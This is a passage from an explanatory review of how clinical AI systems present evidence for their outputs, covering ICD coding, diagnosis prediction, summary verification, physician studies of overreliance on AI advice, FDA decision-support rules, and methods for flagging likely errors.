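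When Cheng and colleagues compared only the words, regardless of location, so that an equally good mention elsewhere would count, the score for supervised attention rose from 43.0 to 56.8. However, this method also counts the "hr" in "every 4 hr" as evidence about heart rate.

The same model was much better with single words. In a sample of 50 outputs, it matched 30 of 33 one-word spans exactly but only 3 of 17 longer ones. It returned "peptic" for "peptic ulcer disease" and "compartment" for "compartment syndrome of left lower extremity". A coder could probably find the full phrase from "peptic", but "compartment" is a poor clue.

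### Evidence without annotations

Annotating charts is expensive, so Edin and colleagues (2024) tried to get comparable evidence from models trained without evidence annotations. *The Anatomy of Evidence* (Beckh, Studeny and colleagues, 2025) describes the approach and tests the resulting models. Training discourages the model from relying on irrelevant words, for instance by penalising it when small changes to the input would change its output a lot. A method called AttInGrad then scores each word by multiplying its attention weight by a gradient-based measure of how strongly the prediction responds to that word.

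The approach still needs some annotations, because AttInGrad gives every word a score and the researchers must choose how high a score counts as evidence. They set this threshold on annotated charts held back for the purpose. This takes far fewer annotations than training does, but a hospital with no annotations would have to guess the threshold.

In about 80% of cases, the best model trained on annotations found at least one of the words that the coders had marked. Exact matches were much rarer. Beckh and colleagues also read the cases with no overlap and judged that the models' evidence meant the same as the coders' in about half of them (46% for the model trained on annotations and 53% for the best one trained without them). They compared the evidence without its surrounding text, so they could not tell whether a matching word referred to the patient or to a relative.

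Some of the words that coders mark as evidence don't justify their codes. One coder marked only "in the distant past" for a code meaning that the patient used to depend on nicotine. Those words come from a sentence about the patient having smoked for seven years, but they don't mention smoking. A system would get a perfect score for returning them and zero for returning "smoked".

### Learning codes from short spans

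Zhang and colleagues propose Span-Centric Learning, which is based on the idea that a model can learn most of what it needs about codes from short phrases. For example, it can learn that "HTN" means high blood pressure without a 2,000-word summary. The model still needs some full documents to learn how to find such phrases.

Zhang and colleagues first built a library of about 200,000 spans, each paired with a code. A 70-billion-parameter language model read coded discharge summaries from MIMIC-IV and extracted a supporting phrase for each code, or reported finding none. The researchers kept up to ten of the most common phrases for each code, then added terms from the official ICD index and code descriptions.

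This left many rare codes with few examples, so the large model wrote new phrases for them. It worked from each code's official description and from accepted phrases for neighbouring codes, changing details such as the side of the body. It then checked whether each phrase sounded like something a clinician would write and whether it supported the code. About a third of the phrases failed the second check at first. The model used the reasons for rejection to write replacements until every phrase passed. People who reviewed 4,645 of the final phrases agreed with about 97% of the model's judgements.

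A smaller model, with 8 billion parameters, then trained in two stages. It first learned to produce the code c from the span e by minimising −log p(c | e). In the second stage, it trained on 248 full documents, writing out each piece of evidence before its code. Every batch in this stage mixed one document with 15 spans from the library, so that the model would retain what it had learned in the first. Without this mixing, its F1 for codes on MDACE fell from 57.2 to 43.8.

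The table shows how the F1 for codes on MDACE rose as Zhang and colleagues added each part.

| What the model learned from | F1 for codes |
|---|---|
| 248 documents with codes only | 36.8 |
| The same documents, with evidence before each code | 43.9 |
| Adding spans from MIMIC-IV and the ICD | 48.9 |
| Adding machine-written spans for rare codes | 53.7 |
| Adding repeated checking and replacement | 57.2 |

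Having the model write the evidence before the codes improved the codes by about 7 points, so here the evidence helped the model as well as the reader. The same 8-billion-parameter model scored 47.0 when trained on about 120,000 full documents with codes only, and 55.7 when those documents also had machine-extracted evidence. The new method was only slightly more accurate than training with machine-extracted evidence, but it took 22 hours instead of 264.

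The method drew on more data than the 248 documents, because many of the spans came from the large MIMIC-IV collection. Professional coders had marked the evidence in only 181 of the 248. A language model supplied the evidence for the other 67, which came from a set of outpatient notes.

An F1 of 57.2 still leaves a lot for a human coder to do. The model missed about 43% of the codes in the answer key, and about 43% of the codes it assigned were not in the key. Evidence can help a coder catch a wrong code but not a missing one, because the system shows no evidence for codes it didn't predict.

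### Why a verbatim quotation can be the wrong evidence

Zhang and colleagues measured the evidence in several ways, for models trained with and without the span library.

| Measure on MDACE | Documents only | Documents and spans |
|---|---|---|
| Quotation appears word for word in the record | 99.3% | 98.9% |
| Any overlap with a human span | 67.1% | 74.5% |
| Overlap above one half (intersection over union) | 47.0% | 54.2% |

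The span library made the evidence agree better with the coders, but the share of verbatim quotations fell slightly. Nearly all the quotations were verbatim with or without the library, and most of the exceptions were harmless, such as "ventricular fibrillation" where the note had "vfib".

A real quotation can mislead by leaving out context, as with the earlier quotation about a drug tested on mice. The risk is greater when the evidence is only about two words long, because it can easily leave out the word that matters, such as "no", "mother" or "2011". An interface could prevent many of these mistakes by showing the whole sentence with the evidence highlighted.

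Some codes also need evidence from more than one passage. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *KREL*, give the example of a code for anaemia caused by chronic kidney disease. Coding rules require it to be paired with a code for the kidney disease itself, so a phrase about anaemia alone can't justify both. The researchers' system extracts clinical descriptions from the note, retrieves possible codes for each, then has a language model check these codes against the full note and some of the coding rules. It keeps codes that the model rates as "possible" as well as those rated "supported", so users would need to see each code's rating.

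The answer key can also be incomplete. One outpatient note describes a woman who hurt her arm when she hit a pole while playing tennis. Span-Centric Learning coded the sprained wrist, the collision and the sport, and quoted the note as evidence for each. The answer key lists only the sprain, so the other two codes counted as errors. Zhang and colleagues argue that the coding guidelines call for them.

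That note also shows how little coding evidence can establish about the patient. The system correctly quoted the doctor's conclusion, "Right wrist sprain", but the examination section describes tenderness in the left wrist. The quotation confirms that the doctor wrote the diagnosis, which may be all a coder needs, but a surgeon would need to know which wrist was injured.

### Predicting a diagnosis that nobody has written down

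A system that predicts a future diagnosis can only collect signs that make the diagnosis more or less likely, because no doctor has recorded it yet. McInerney and colleagues used MIMIC-III to build such a system for intensive-care patients, covering cancer, pneumonia and pulmonary oedema (fluid in the lungs).

The researchers first needed to know what each patient turned out to have. Billing codes were too imprecise about timing, so a language model read each patient's later notes and extracted the diagnoses that doctors stated with confidence. Clinicians judged about 80% or more of the extracted diagnoses correct for each condition. The prediction system had to work from earlier notes, because a note that stated the diagnosis would reveal the answer.

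To collect evidence, the language model reads each earlier note and answers yes or no to questions such as whether the patient is at risk of pneumonia. If the answer is yes, it writes a short snippet explaining why. ClinicalBERT, a version of BERT trained on clinical notes, then turns each snippet eⱼ into a vector f(eⱼ). For E snippets, the estimated probability of diagnosis i is

pᵢ = σ( bᵢ + (1/E) Σⱼ wᵢ · f(eⱼ) )

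The function σ turns log-odds into a probability, and bᵢ is the log-odds of the diagnosis among patients in general. The vector wᵢ is learned, and wᵢ · f(eⱼ) is the contribution of snippet j. Each snippet's contribution does not depend on the others, so the model is additive and can also show the risk that each snippet would imply by itself.

Here is an invented patient, in a group where 20% of patients have pneumonia.

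| Snippet | Contribution to log-odds | Risk from this snippet alone |
|---|---|---|
| New shadow on the chest X-ray | +2.4 | 73% |
| Cough | +0.6 | 31% |
| No fever | −0.9 | 9% |

The average contribution is 0.7, which gives a combined risk of 33%. A doctor can see that the X-ray accounts for most of the increase and that the lack of fever lowers the risk. These numbers faithfully describe how the snippets produce the prediction, but they don't explain why ClinicalBERT led to a contribution of 2.4 for the shadow.

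The additive formula cannot represent two signs that mean little separately but a lot together. Averaging also makes it sensitive to repetition. If a doctor copied the X-ray finding into another note and the system retrieved it twice, the risk in this example would rise from 33% to 44%, with no new information about the patient. Retrieving an irrelevant snippet with a contribution of zero instead would lower the risk to 30%. The clinicians who tested the system noticed 21 nearly duplicate snippets, which the researchers left out of the results.

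The system ranks snippets by the average of their squared contributions across the three conditions. Strong evidence against a diagnosis can therefore rank as high as strong evidence for one, so a doctor sees some of both.

Four clinicians, who were also co-authors, reviewed 24 patients' records and rated 37.8% of the full system's top snippets as useful or very useful. The rate was 24.2% when the system ranked snippets by the language model's confidence in its own text, and 25.6% when it used sentences taken directly from the record. The clinicians rated only about 55 snippets from each version, and one of them gave the full system the lowest rate of the three. The ranking probably helps, but even with it, the clinicians did not find most of the evidence useful.

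The language model often wrote the snippets in its own words, so they could also be false. Of 108 snippets, 42 were not copied from a note, and five of these were at least partly invented. One described a bleeding lesion in the colon that, according to the note, the patient no longer had. The clinicians had rated three of the five as useful. An invented sign can look as relevant as a real one, so the interface should let doctors open the original note.

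Evidence changed the clinicians' estimates in seven cases. In two, clinicians raised their estimate of a condition that later notes confirmed. In one of these, evidence of a heart-rhythm problem led a clinician to change pulmonary oedema from "unlikely" to "somewhat likely". The other five changes, mostly increases, were for conditions that later notes did not confirm. The researchers suggest that the system may help doctors miss fewer diagnoses but also lead to more false alarms.

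### Checking generated statements against the record

Language models can also write summaries of a patient's stay. VeriFact, which Chung and colleagues described in 2025, partly automates checking them. It splits each summary into simple statements, retrieves related passages from the patient's notes, and uses a language model to assess whether the notes support each statement. VeriFact agreed with the clinicians' combined verdicts up to 92.7% of the time, while the highest agreement between clinicians was 88.5%. This doesn't quite show that VeriFact checks better than a clinician, because combined verdicts contain fewer random mistakes than one person's and so are easier to agree with.

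DOSSIER, a system from 2024, checks claims against the tables in a record, which hold vital signs, medicines and laboratory results. A language model translates the claim into a database query without access to the patient's data, and the rows that the query returns are the evidence. A query can cover every row, which helps with claims that no single passage can confirm. For example, an empty result can show that the tables contain no dose of penicillin, as long as the query includes every name for the drug, but it can't rule out a dose given at another hospital.

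Neither system can detect a mistake in the record itself, such as a wrong allergy that three notes repeat.

ArchEHR-QA is a public competition in which systems answer patients' questions from their clinical notes and cite the supporting sentences. *Overview of the ArchEHR-QA 2025 Shared Task on Grounded Question Answering* (Soni, Gayen and Demner-Fushman, 2025) describes the first round. Annotators marked each sentence of a note excerpt as essential, supplementary or not relevant. The strict F1 score counts only the essential sentences as correct.

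In one case, a patient asks whether medicine could have cleared the sludge from a bile duct without a procedure called ERCP. Sentences 1, 5, 6 and 7 of the excerpt are essential. A sample answer cites sentences 1, 3, 7 and 8, so its precision and recall are both 2/4. It cites sentence 1 for the claim that medicine alone may not clear the blockage, but sentence 1 describes the stents that doctors inserted and doesn't mention medicine. The citation still counts as correct because the score depends on which sentences the answer cites, not on the claims it cites them for.

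Scores also depend heavily on the answer key. One team had the best strict F1 in 2025, at 60.5, before the organisers finished reconciling the annotations. With the revised key, the same submission scored 50.1 and ranked twelfth on this measure, and the best score was 58.8.

The 2026 round scored separate parts of the task. Majeedi, Gajjala and colleagues (2026) report the leading results in *Neural at ArchEHR-QA 2026*. Their own entry came first in evidence identification, where the system picks the sentences needed to answer a question, with a strict F1 of 63.7. In alignment, the system receives an answer written by a clinician and links each sentence of it to supporting sentences in the notes. The best F1 for alignment was 81.5, so finding support is evidently easier once someone has written a good answer. Because clinicians wrote those answers, the alignment score doesn't show whether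 the notes support a system's own answers.

Of the sentences that the winning entry picked as evidence, about 60% were essential, about 18% were supplementary, and only about 22% were irrelevant. Its more serious problem was missing about a third of the essential sentences.

Arvan, Haeri and colleagues (2026), in *UIC-AIHealth4All at ArchEHR-QA 2026*, tried to make evidence identification more like alignment. Their system drafts several answers and then selects the sentences needed to support them. It came third with 62.9, less than a point behind the winner, which classified sentences without drafting an answer. With only 47 test cases, the difference could easily be due to chance. Drafting first is also risky, as Wallat and colleagues' work on post-rationalisation makes clear, because if the draft is wrong, the system will look for sentences that fit it and may miss the one that would correct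 it.

All these entries worked from excerpts that the organisers had selected. In the 2025 test, the excerpts averaged 380 words and 26 sentences. A system in a hospital would first have to find the right few paragraphs among all the patient's notes, and any mistakes in that search would add to the mistakes measured by the scores.

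## Do clinicians check the evidence, and does it improve their work?

A doctor who admits a patient with heart failure may have hundreds of old notes to read. *Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models* (Verma, Alsentzer and colleagues, 2025) describes a system meant to reduce this reading. It uses a checklist, drawn up with medical experts, of facts that matter in heart failure, such as earlier heart procedures and current medicines. GPT-4o searches selected recent notes for each item, then writes a summary from what it finds. The summary ends with a list of the type and date of each source note.

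Eight physicians reviewed the records of the same eight patients and answered 19 questions about each, alternating between having only the record and having the summary as well. With the summary, they averaged 9.45 minutes per patient and got 86.7% of answers right. Without it, they averaged 10.30 minutes and got 88.1% right. Neither difference was statistically significant, as there were only about 30 reviews in each condition and the results varied a lot. By a rough calculation, the results are compatible with the summary saving nearly three minutes or adding one, and with accuracy falling by five percentage points or rising by nearly three. Practice had a clearer effect, since physicians averaged 12.50 minutes on their first patient and 8.57 on their last.

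The abstract gives another pair of accuracy figures, 88.0% with summaries and 86.4% without. These figures compare answers physicians took from the summary with answers they took from the record. The physicians chose which questions to answer from the summary and may have picked the ones it answered most clearly, so this comparison can't show that the summary made them more accurate.

The physicians had to report using the record if they opened it at any point, even just to check the summary. They relied on the summary alone for 69.5% of questions, so they checked it against the record for at most 30.5%. They relied on it alone for 82.7% of questions about heart procedures, but only 27.6% of questions about reasons not to prescribe ACE inhibitors, a type of heart drug. Verma and colleagues suggest that doctors more readily accept that something in a summary is true than that something missing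 from it is also missing from the record. This caution is sensible because no single note can confirm that something is absent, such as an allergy.

All eight physicians said they were likely or very likely to use the summaries in practice, and seven said the summaries would save time. Verma and colleagues think the experiment may understate the benefit, because doctors at work face interruptions and return to the same record several times. That is possible, but the physicians' expectations do not measure time saved. The physicians liked having references but disliked scrolling to the bottom of the summary to find them.

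### One click to the source

*Sentence-Level Provenance for AI Medical Record Summarization in a Click-to-Inspect Interface* (Parambath, Pulpo and Hartman, 2026) tested a design that removes the scrolling. When a clinician clicks any sentence of the summary, the source note opens beside it with the matching sentence highlighted.

To find the match, a language model turns each sentence into a vector. The system then computes the cosine similarity between the summary sentence's vector a and the vector b of each sentence in the source note:

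cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The score is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The system links to the sentence with the highest score and classifies the match as "verified" if the score is at least 0.70. Clinicians helped choose this threshold by looking at matches, but nobody formally validated it.

A sentence can be worded like a claim without supporting it, and can even contradict it. For example, a summary might say "patient has a history of seizures" when the note says "patient has no history of seizures". If the vectors simply counted words, the two sentences would share five of their six words and score 5 / (√6 × √6), or 0.83, which is well above the threshold. The vectors in the real system capture meaning better than word counts do, but they measure how closely two sentences are related, not whether one entails the other. A doctor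 who relied on the "verified" category without clicking on the sentence would miss the "no".

The system also links each summary sentence to only one sentence in the note. If a summary sentence gives a diagnosis, a date and a dose that come from three different sentences in the note, the highlighted sentence may confirm only one of them.

The 46 participants, who ranged from medical students to senior doctors, gave the design an average of 86.25 out of 100 on a standard usability questionnaire. They said that quick access to the source made the summary easier to trust. But Parambath and colleagues did not measure how long checking took or whether clinicians noticed false statements. The two patient charts were synthetic, and one author was from Abstractive Health, the vendor. Moderators also watched the participants over video, which may have encouraged them to click.

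Links from a summary to its source can't show what the summary leaves out. *CARE* (2026) describes a system that flags important source sentences missing from the summary. When three clinicians, all co-authors of the paper, tried it, the share of omissions they found for themselves rose by 9.9 percentage points, but the increase was not statistically significant.

### Doctors who had to read the citations

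*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) required physicians to assess the sources, which those in the heart-failure study could ignore. The 46 participants, from 21 countries, each answered 16 multiple-choice questions about skin disease. After answering alone, they saw the answer from a system called CORA and the passages it cited. They judged whether each passage supported CORA's answer, then kept or changed their own.

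Physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% when they used CORA. Over 736 decisions, they corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones. CORA was right in 171 cases where the physician had initially been wrong, and wrong in 48 where the physician had initially been right. Its own accuracy was therefore about 87.5%, so the physicians would have done better by accepting all its answers.

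The table shows what physicians did in those 171 and 48 cases.

| Before seeing CORA's answer | What the physician then did | At least one passage seemed supportive | No passage seemed supportive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, CORA right | Changed to the right answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| Physician right, CORA wrong | Kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

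When physicians thought a passage supported CORA's wrong answer, they usually gave up their own correct one. Chanda and colleagues attribute this to passages that concern the right disease or drug but don't contain the fact needed to answer the question.

Physicians still had good reason to consider the passages. For 192 questions, three physicians rated the same passages. CORA was right on 87.5% of these questions overall, on 92.9% of those where most of the physicians saw support, and on 65.8% of the rest. These figures imply that about 85% of its right answers and 46% of its wrong ones came with a passage that seemed supportive. A physician could therefore learn more from missing support, which lowered the chance that CORA was right by about 22 points, than from apparent support, which raised it by only about 5.

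It is less clear that the passages caused physicians to change their minds. Physicians rated the passages after seeing CORA's answer, so those who already found the answer convincing may have read the passages more generously. The 35% figure is also based on only 23 decisions. Since every participant saw citations, the experiment can't show whether physicians would have resisted wrong answers better without them.

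The selection of questions also favoured CORA. Chanda and colleagues used only the 45.5% of the original pool for which CORA classified the material it had found as sufficient. It would presumably make more mistakes on the rest, and doctors would probably see weaker passages.

### Planted errors

Some researchers insert errors into the advice so that they know what doctors should catch. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial in which 44 physicians in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They were free to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations and conventional resources. For half the physicians, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors.

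Physicians offered ChatGPT recommendations with errors in three cases averaged 73.3%, compared with 84.9% for those offered unaltered recommendations. If the errors affected only those three cases, scores on them fell by about 23 points, twice the overall difference. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so some physicians may never have seen the errors. The recommendations had no citations, so the trial measures how much physicians defer to advice, not how evidence affects their work.

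A study of mammograms suggests that clinicians don't always catch a wrong suggestion, even with the evidence in view. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review, describes the study, in which Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were right, to make the system seem credible, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%. Every radiologist could examine the mammogram itself, although reading one takes much more judgement than reading a sentence.

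Explanations of image models have not reliably stopped clinicians from relying on them too much. Chanda and colleagues cite a study of heatmaps, which colour the parts of an image that influenced a model. The heatmaps made radiologists defer faster to both right and wrong diagnoses. The review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that explanations don't consistently reduce overreliance and that people defer more when an output is harder to check.

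Doctors also miss errors in routine writing. Biro and colleagues (2025) asked primary-care doctors to review AI-drafted replies to patients, some of which contained errors. According to a summary by epocrates, a medical reference service, the doctors sent 35% to 45% of the erroneous drafts unedited, and 75% of the doctors considered the drafts safe. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that doctors missed, on average, two thirds of the erroneous messages. This is higher than the share sent unedited because a doctor can edit a draft and still leave the error in it.

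Warning physicians about possible errors in a model's advice can improve their diagnostic reasoning. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial in which 72 physicians trained to use AI assessed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which again contained planted errors in three. Half the physicians also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic light and an accuracy rating based on the judgements of three other language models. They scored 7.6 points higher than the other half (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). Because they saw both the benchmark accuracy and the case ratings, the trial can't show which one helped. The traffic light is a second opinion rather than evidence, so a physician who sees red still has to find out what is wrong.

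### Reasoning and lists of diagnoses

*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of presenting a model's advice to 101 American radiologists, who received 20 cases, each with a short description and at least one scan. One group had no help. The others saw GPT-4's diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with short reasons, or step-by-step reasoning that led to one diagnosis.

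Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 points more accurate than those with no help. The gains from the plain diagnosis (5.0 points) and the list (2.5 points) were not statistically significant. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that reasoning helps doctors identify and correct the model's errors.

The figures for wrong diagnoses don't fit this conclusion well. When the model's diagnosis and explanation were both wrong, radiologists' answers matched its diagnosis 30.4% of the time in the reasoning group and 30.6% in the group that saw the plain diagnosis. The reasoning seems to have made no difference to how often radiologists followed bad advice. GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it wrote out its reasoning and 75% when it gave a plain diagnosis, so part of the benefit may have come from better advice. The reasoning group still had an advantage when Spitzer and colleagues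 adjusted for the model's correctness, but not when they kept only the cases where the model was consistently right or consistently wrong across formats. They point out that this also removed cases in which the model's help could matter most.

The ranked lists had the worst result. When the diagnosis at the top was wrong, between 63% and 80% of answers matched it, depending on whether the explanation was right. The lists did not fully follow Miller's proposal to show evidence for and against several options, because they showed doctors the model's top answer and gave reasons for each diagnosis without the evidence against it. The result is uncertain, because the model's first choice was wrong in only seven of the 20 cases, and the other formats produced errors on partly different cases.

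### Records of use at work

*Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) used hospital software logs to study 75 health professionals in New York whose system drafted replies to patients' messages. They used 19.4% of the drafts, and the rate rose from 12% to 20% after changes to the prompt. This is very different from the willingness to use AI that doctors report in surveys. But staff didn't necessarily find errors in the drafts they left unused, because the system wrote one for every message, including the 80% that received no reply. The logs also don't record whether anyone checked a draft against the patient's notes.

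In a trial with real patients, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* looked for signs that doctors were copying the judgement of PreA, a chatbot that helped prepare patients' consultations with specialists. The specialists' notes showed no significant difference from notes on consultations without PreA in history-taking, examination, diagnosis, tests or treatment. This is some evidence against wholesale copying, but it could also mean that the chatbot had little influence on decisions. The researchers planted no errors, so the trial can't show whether doctors would have noticed a wrong assessment.

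### What clinicians ask for

*Explainable AI for Clinical Outcome Prediction* (Hou and Wang, 2025) asked 32 clinicians, 78% of them nurses, to compare four explanations of a model that predicts whether a patient in intensive care will die in hospital. Fifteen preferred reasons written by GPT-4, and twelve preferred the words that LIME highlighted. Nobody ranked attention highlights first, and 21 complained that they were irrelevant, since they included words such as "of" and "with".

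GPT-4's reasons were the most popular, but they had no direct connection to the prediction, which a separate model had made. GPT-4 received the note and the outcome, then wrote three reasons for that outcome and three against it. A nurse could still check those reasons against the note. However, Hou and Wang had removed examples with obvious mistakes, so the survey can't show whether people would notice a bad reason.

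The fourth explanation showed three similar past patients. Many participants said it increased their trust, but it ranked last for use in practice. The system retrieved only patients whose outcome, death or survival, matched its prediction. Suppose that 27 of the 30 most similar patients survived. If the system wrongly predicted death, it could still show the three who died, and the doctor would not see the 27 who survived. Showing the outcomes of all 30 would give the doctor a rough estimate of the risk of death, here 10%, and a reason to question the prediction.

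*Artificial intelligence in primary care* (Chan, Kirubaharan and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 32 studies and found that clinicians want tools that fit into their existing work and leave decisions to them. Clinicians value help with paperwork, but checking what a generative system has written adds work. Most of the studies collected opinions, so they are better evidence of what might discourage clinicians from using a tool than of what would help them catch its mistakes.

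### The US rule on independent review

In the United States, whether a doctor can check a recommendation also affects how the law treats the software. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, which can include software and may need FDA clearance or approval before sale. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some software that supports clinical decisions. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets the exemption, but its recommendations are not binding. It was issued on 29 January and replaced a version issued 23 days earlier.

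Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026) reproduces the text. To qualify, software must meet four conditions:

- It does not analyse medical images, signals from diagnostic tests, or patterns such as a heart trace.
- It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's symptoms or a clinical guideline.
- It supports health professionals or gives them recommendations, without replacing their judgement.
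- It is intended to let the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

Software that reads mammograms therefore can't qualify, however good its explanations are. Nor can software that gives recommendations to patients.

For the fourth condition, the FDA recommends that developers state who the software is for and what information it needs. They should also describe in plain language how they built and tested it, so that doctors can judge whether the patients in the data resemble theirs. For each recommendation, the software should show the relevant facts about the patient and point out anything missing or unexpected. These facts help a doctor check a single recommendation, while the description of the data is more useful to a hospital deciding whether to adopt the software. The FDA also warns against giving doctors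 too much information at once.

The FDA says that software for urgent decisions does not meet the fourth condition, because the doctor is unlikely to have time to review the basis for its advice. The agency does not intend to enforce device rules on a program that estimates a patient's risk of future cardiovascular events from routine data, provided the program meets the other conditions. It would still oversee a program that predicts such an event within the next 24 hours. According to a commentary in the National Law Review, many situations in health care could count as time-critical, so developers still face a risk that the FDA will treat their tools as devices.

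The fourth condition concerns what the software is meant to let doctors do, not how often they do it. In Verma and colleagues' study, physicians could open the record for every question but mostly didn't. In Chanda and colleagues' study, physicians assessed every citation but still accepted many wrong answers that seemed to have support. The FDA says some developers may need usability tests to find out whether their software meets the condition. A test of only whether doctors could find the source would miss both problems, so it would also need to include some wrong recommendations and measure how many the doctors rejected.

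## Can interpretability tell which predictions are likely to be wrong?

Evidence for a prediction helps only if someone reads it, and a hospital or an insurer may produce far more predictions than its staff can check. The staff need a way to pick out the predictions most likely to be wrong. The obvious signal is the model's confidence, which is the probability it assigns to its answer. Interpretability methods, which examine how a model produces its output, take extra work, so they are worth using for this purpose only if they find mistakes that confidence misses.

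### Reviewing 200 predictions out of 1,000

In selective prediction, a system answers only the cases it is likely to get right and passes the rest to a person. *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes this as a trade-off between risk and coverage. Coverage is the share of predictions the system handles alone, and risk is the share of those that are wrong.

Suppose a system makes 1,000 predictions, 100 of them wrong, and a person has time to review 200. Coverage, the share of predictions accepted without review, is then 80%. If the person picks the 200 at random, they will see about 20 mistakes and leave about 80 among the other 800, so the risk, the error rate among unreviewed predictions, stays at 10%. Now suppose a signal flags 70% of the wrong predictions and 10% of the right ones, which makes 70 + 90 = 160 flags. If the person reviews all of these and 40 others at random, they will see about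 71 mistakes and leave about 29 among the other 800, so the risk falls to 3.6%.

The person may still accept some of the 71 mistakes they see. In González and colleagues' experiment, people who heard the evidence sentence accepted 34% of mistakes. At that rate, the person would catch about 47 of the 71.

Researchers usually measure a signal by its AUROC, the probability that it rates a randomly chosen wrong prediction as more doubtful than a randomly chosen right one. A useless signal scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1. The AUROC doesn't depend on how common mistakes are, but the share of flagged predictions that are wrong does. If only 10 of the 1,000 predictions were wrong, the signal above would flag 7 mistakes and 99 right predictions.

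### Explanations as clues for a second model

Ye and Durrett (2021), in *Can Explanations Be Useful for Calibrating Black Box Models?*, used explanations that no person ever had to read. They took a model trained to answer questions about Wikipedia passages and gave it less familiar questions. For each answer, LIME gave every word i a score φᵢ for its influence. The researchers then added up the scores for each type of word v:

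F(v) = Σ φᵢ, over all words i of type v

One type is proper nouns in the question. If these names had little influence on the answer, the model may have matched the question to the wrong sentence. A second model learned from 500 graded answers which totals tend to go with mistakes, then rated new answers.

To compare the signals, Ye and Durrett ranked the answers by each one and measured the average quality of the most trusted answers at every level of coverage. The table gives the overall scores, out of 100.

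| Questions | Model's confidence | Confidence, text lengths and word types | The same, with LIME scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia, with a misleading sentence added | 70.9 | 77.4 | 83.9 |
| TriviaQA (web pages) | 76.7 | 77.6 | 78.7 |
| HotpotQA (several steps of reasoning) | 75.7 | 76.6 | 78.2 |

The explanations helped a lot against misleading sentences written to fool models, but on the other two sets they added only 1 to 2 points to what simpler features achieved. The gain was also largest when the system answered few questions. With misleading sentences, answer quality rose from 72.4 to 92.3 when the system answered a quarter of the questions, but from 70.4 to 75.9 when it answered three quarters. On TriviaQA, answer quality rose from 71.0 to 72.3 when the system answered three quarters. A reviewer who can check only 200 of 1,000 predictions leaves 800 unchecked, which is closest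 to the three-quarters case.

A second model trained on the misleading sentences did worse than plain confidence on the other two sets. But training on TriviaQA helped on HotpotQA, and training on HotpotQA helped on TriviaQA. The method also has to run the original model many times for each answer. When Ye and Durrett instead used the 500 examples to retrain the original model, its plain confidence scored 92.7 on the misleading sentences. Their method therefore makes most sense when the user can't retrain the model. *CATfOOD* (2023) extended the method to explanations based on attention and gradients.

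### Missing and conflicting evidence

Reviewers could focus on predictions that have no evidence. In Chanda and colleagues' dermatology experiment, for about 20% of CORA's answers, most of the physicians who rated the passages saw no support, and about 34% of those answers were wrong. At these rates, a reviewer who checked only the unsupported answers out of 1,000 would read about 200 and see about 68 of the 125 mistakes, compared with 25 in a random 200. But physicians had to read every passage to find the unsupported answers, so this method would save time only if a program could find them instead.

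*From Attribution to Abstention* (2026) tries to identify likely errors in clinical summaries by using the model's attention to score how well the source supports each sentence. In one example, a summary linked a patient's skin condition to polycystic ovary syndrome, which the conversation with the doctor never mentioned. That sentence scored 0.016, while a faithful one scored 0.027. This example doesn't show how often the method works.

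Other programs compare each statement with its source, as VeriFact does, but many of their flags are false alarms. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) reports an audit of 606 flags on answers about heart disease. Only 284 were real hallucinations, and 235 were mistakes by the checking program. The rest mostly reflected differences between sources or between versions of the guidelines. Flags that appeared in all four arms of the experiment were right 56% of the time, compared with 26% for flags that appeared in only one arm.

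Most of the real hallucinations were near misses, such as a slightly wrong numerical cut-off. These are hard to find by looking for missing evidence, because a relevant passage exists but differs from the answer in one detail. According to *Faithful by Design* (2026), entailment scores can also fail, giving a normal score to a plausible claim about a clinical trial that the trial's record neither supports nor contradicts.

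Strong evidence for two rival labels could be another sign that a prediction is likely to be wrong. A developer could have Pruthi and colleagues' system extract a span for each label, score both spans and flag the reviews where the scores are close. No published experiment appears to have measured whether this finds more mistakes than using the model's confidence alone. It would probably produce false alarms on reviews like the favourable one that quotes hostile critics. It would also miss mistakes where all the extracted evidence supports the wrong label.

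### Reading a model's activations

A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's activations. If hₜ is the list of activations for token t, a linear probe estimates the probability of a mistake there as

pₜ = σ(w · hₜ + b)

where σ turns any number into a probability, and w and b come from training on marked examples. The probe needs only the numbers the model computes anyway, so it costs almost nothing to run.

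Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, trained probes to find invented names, dates and citations in long answers. Claude 4 Sonnet searched the web for each name, date and citation and labeled whether it found support. The probes learned to predict these labels, and each item's score was the highest score of any token in it.

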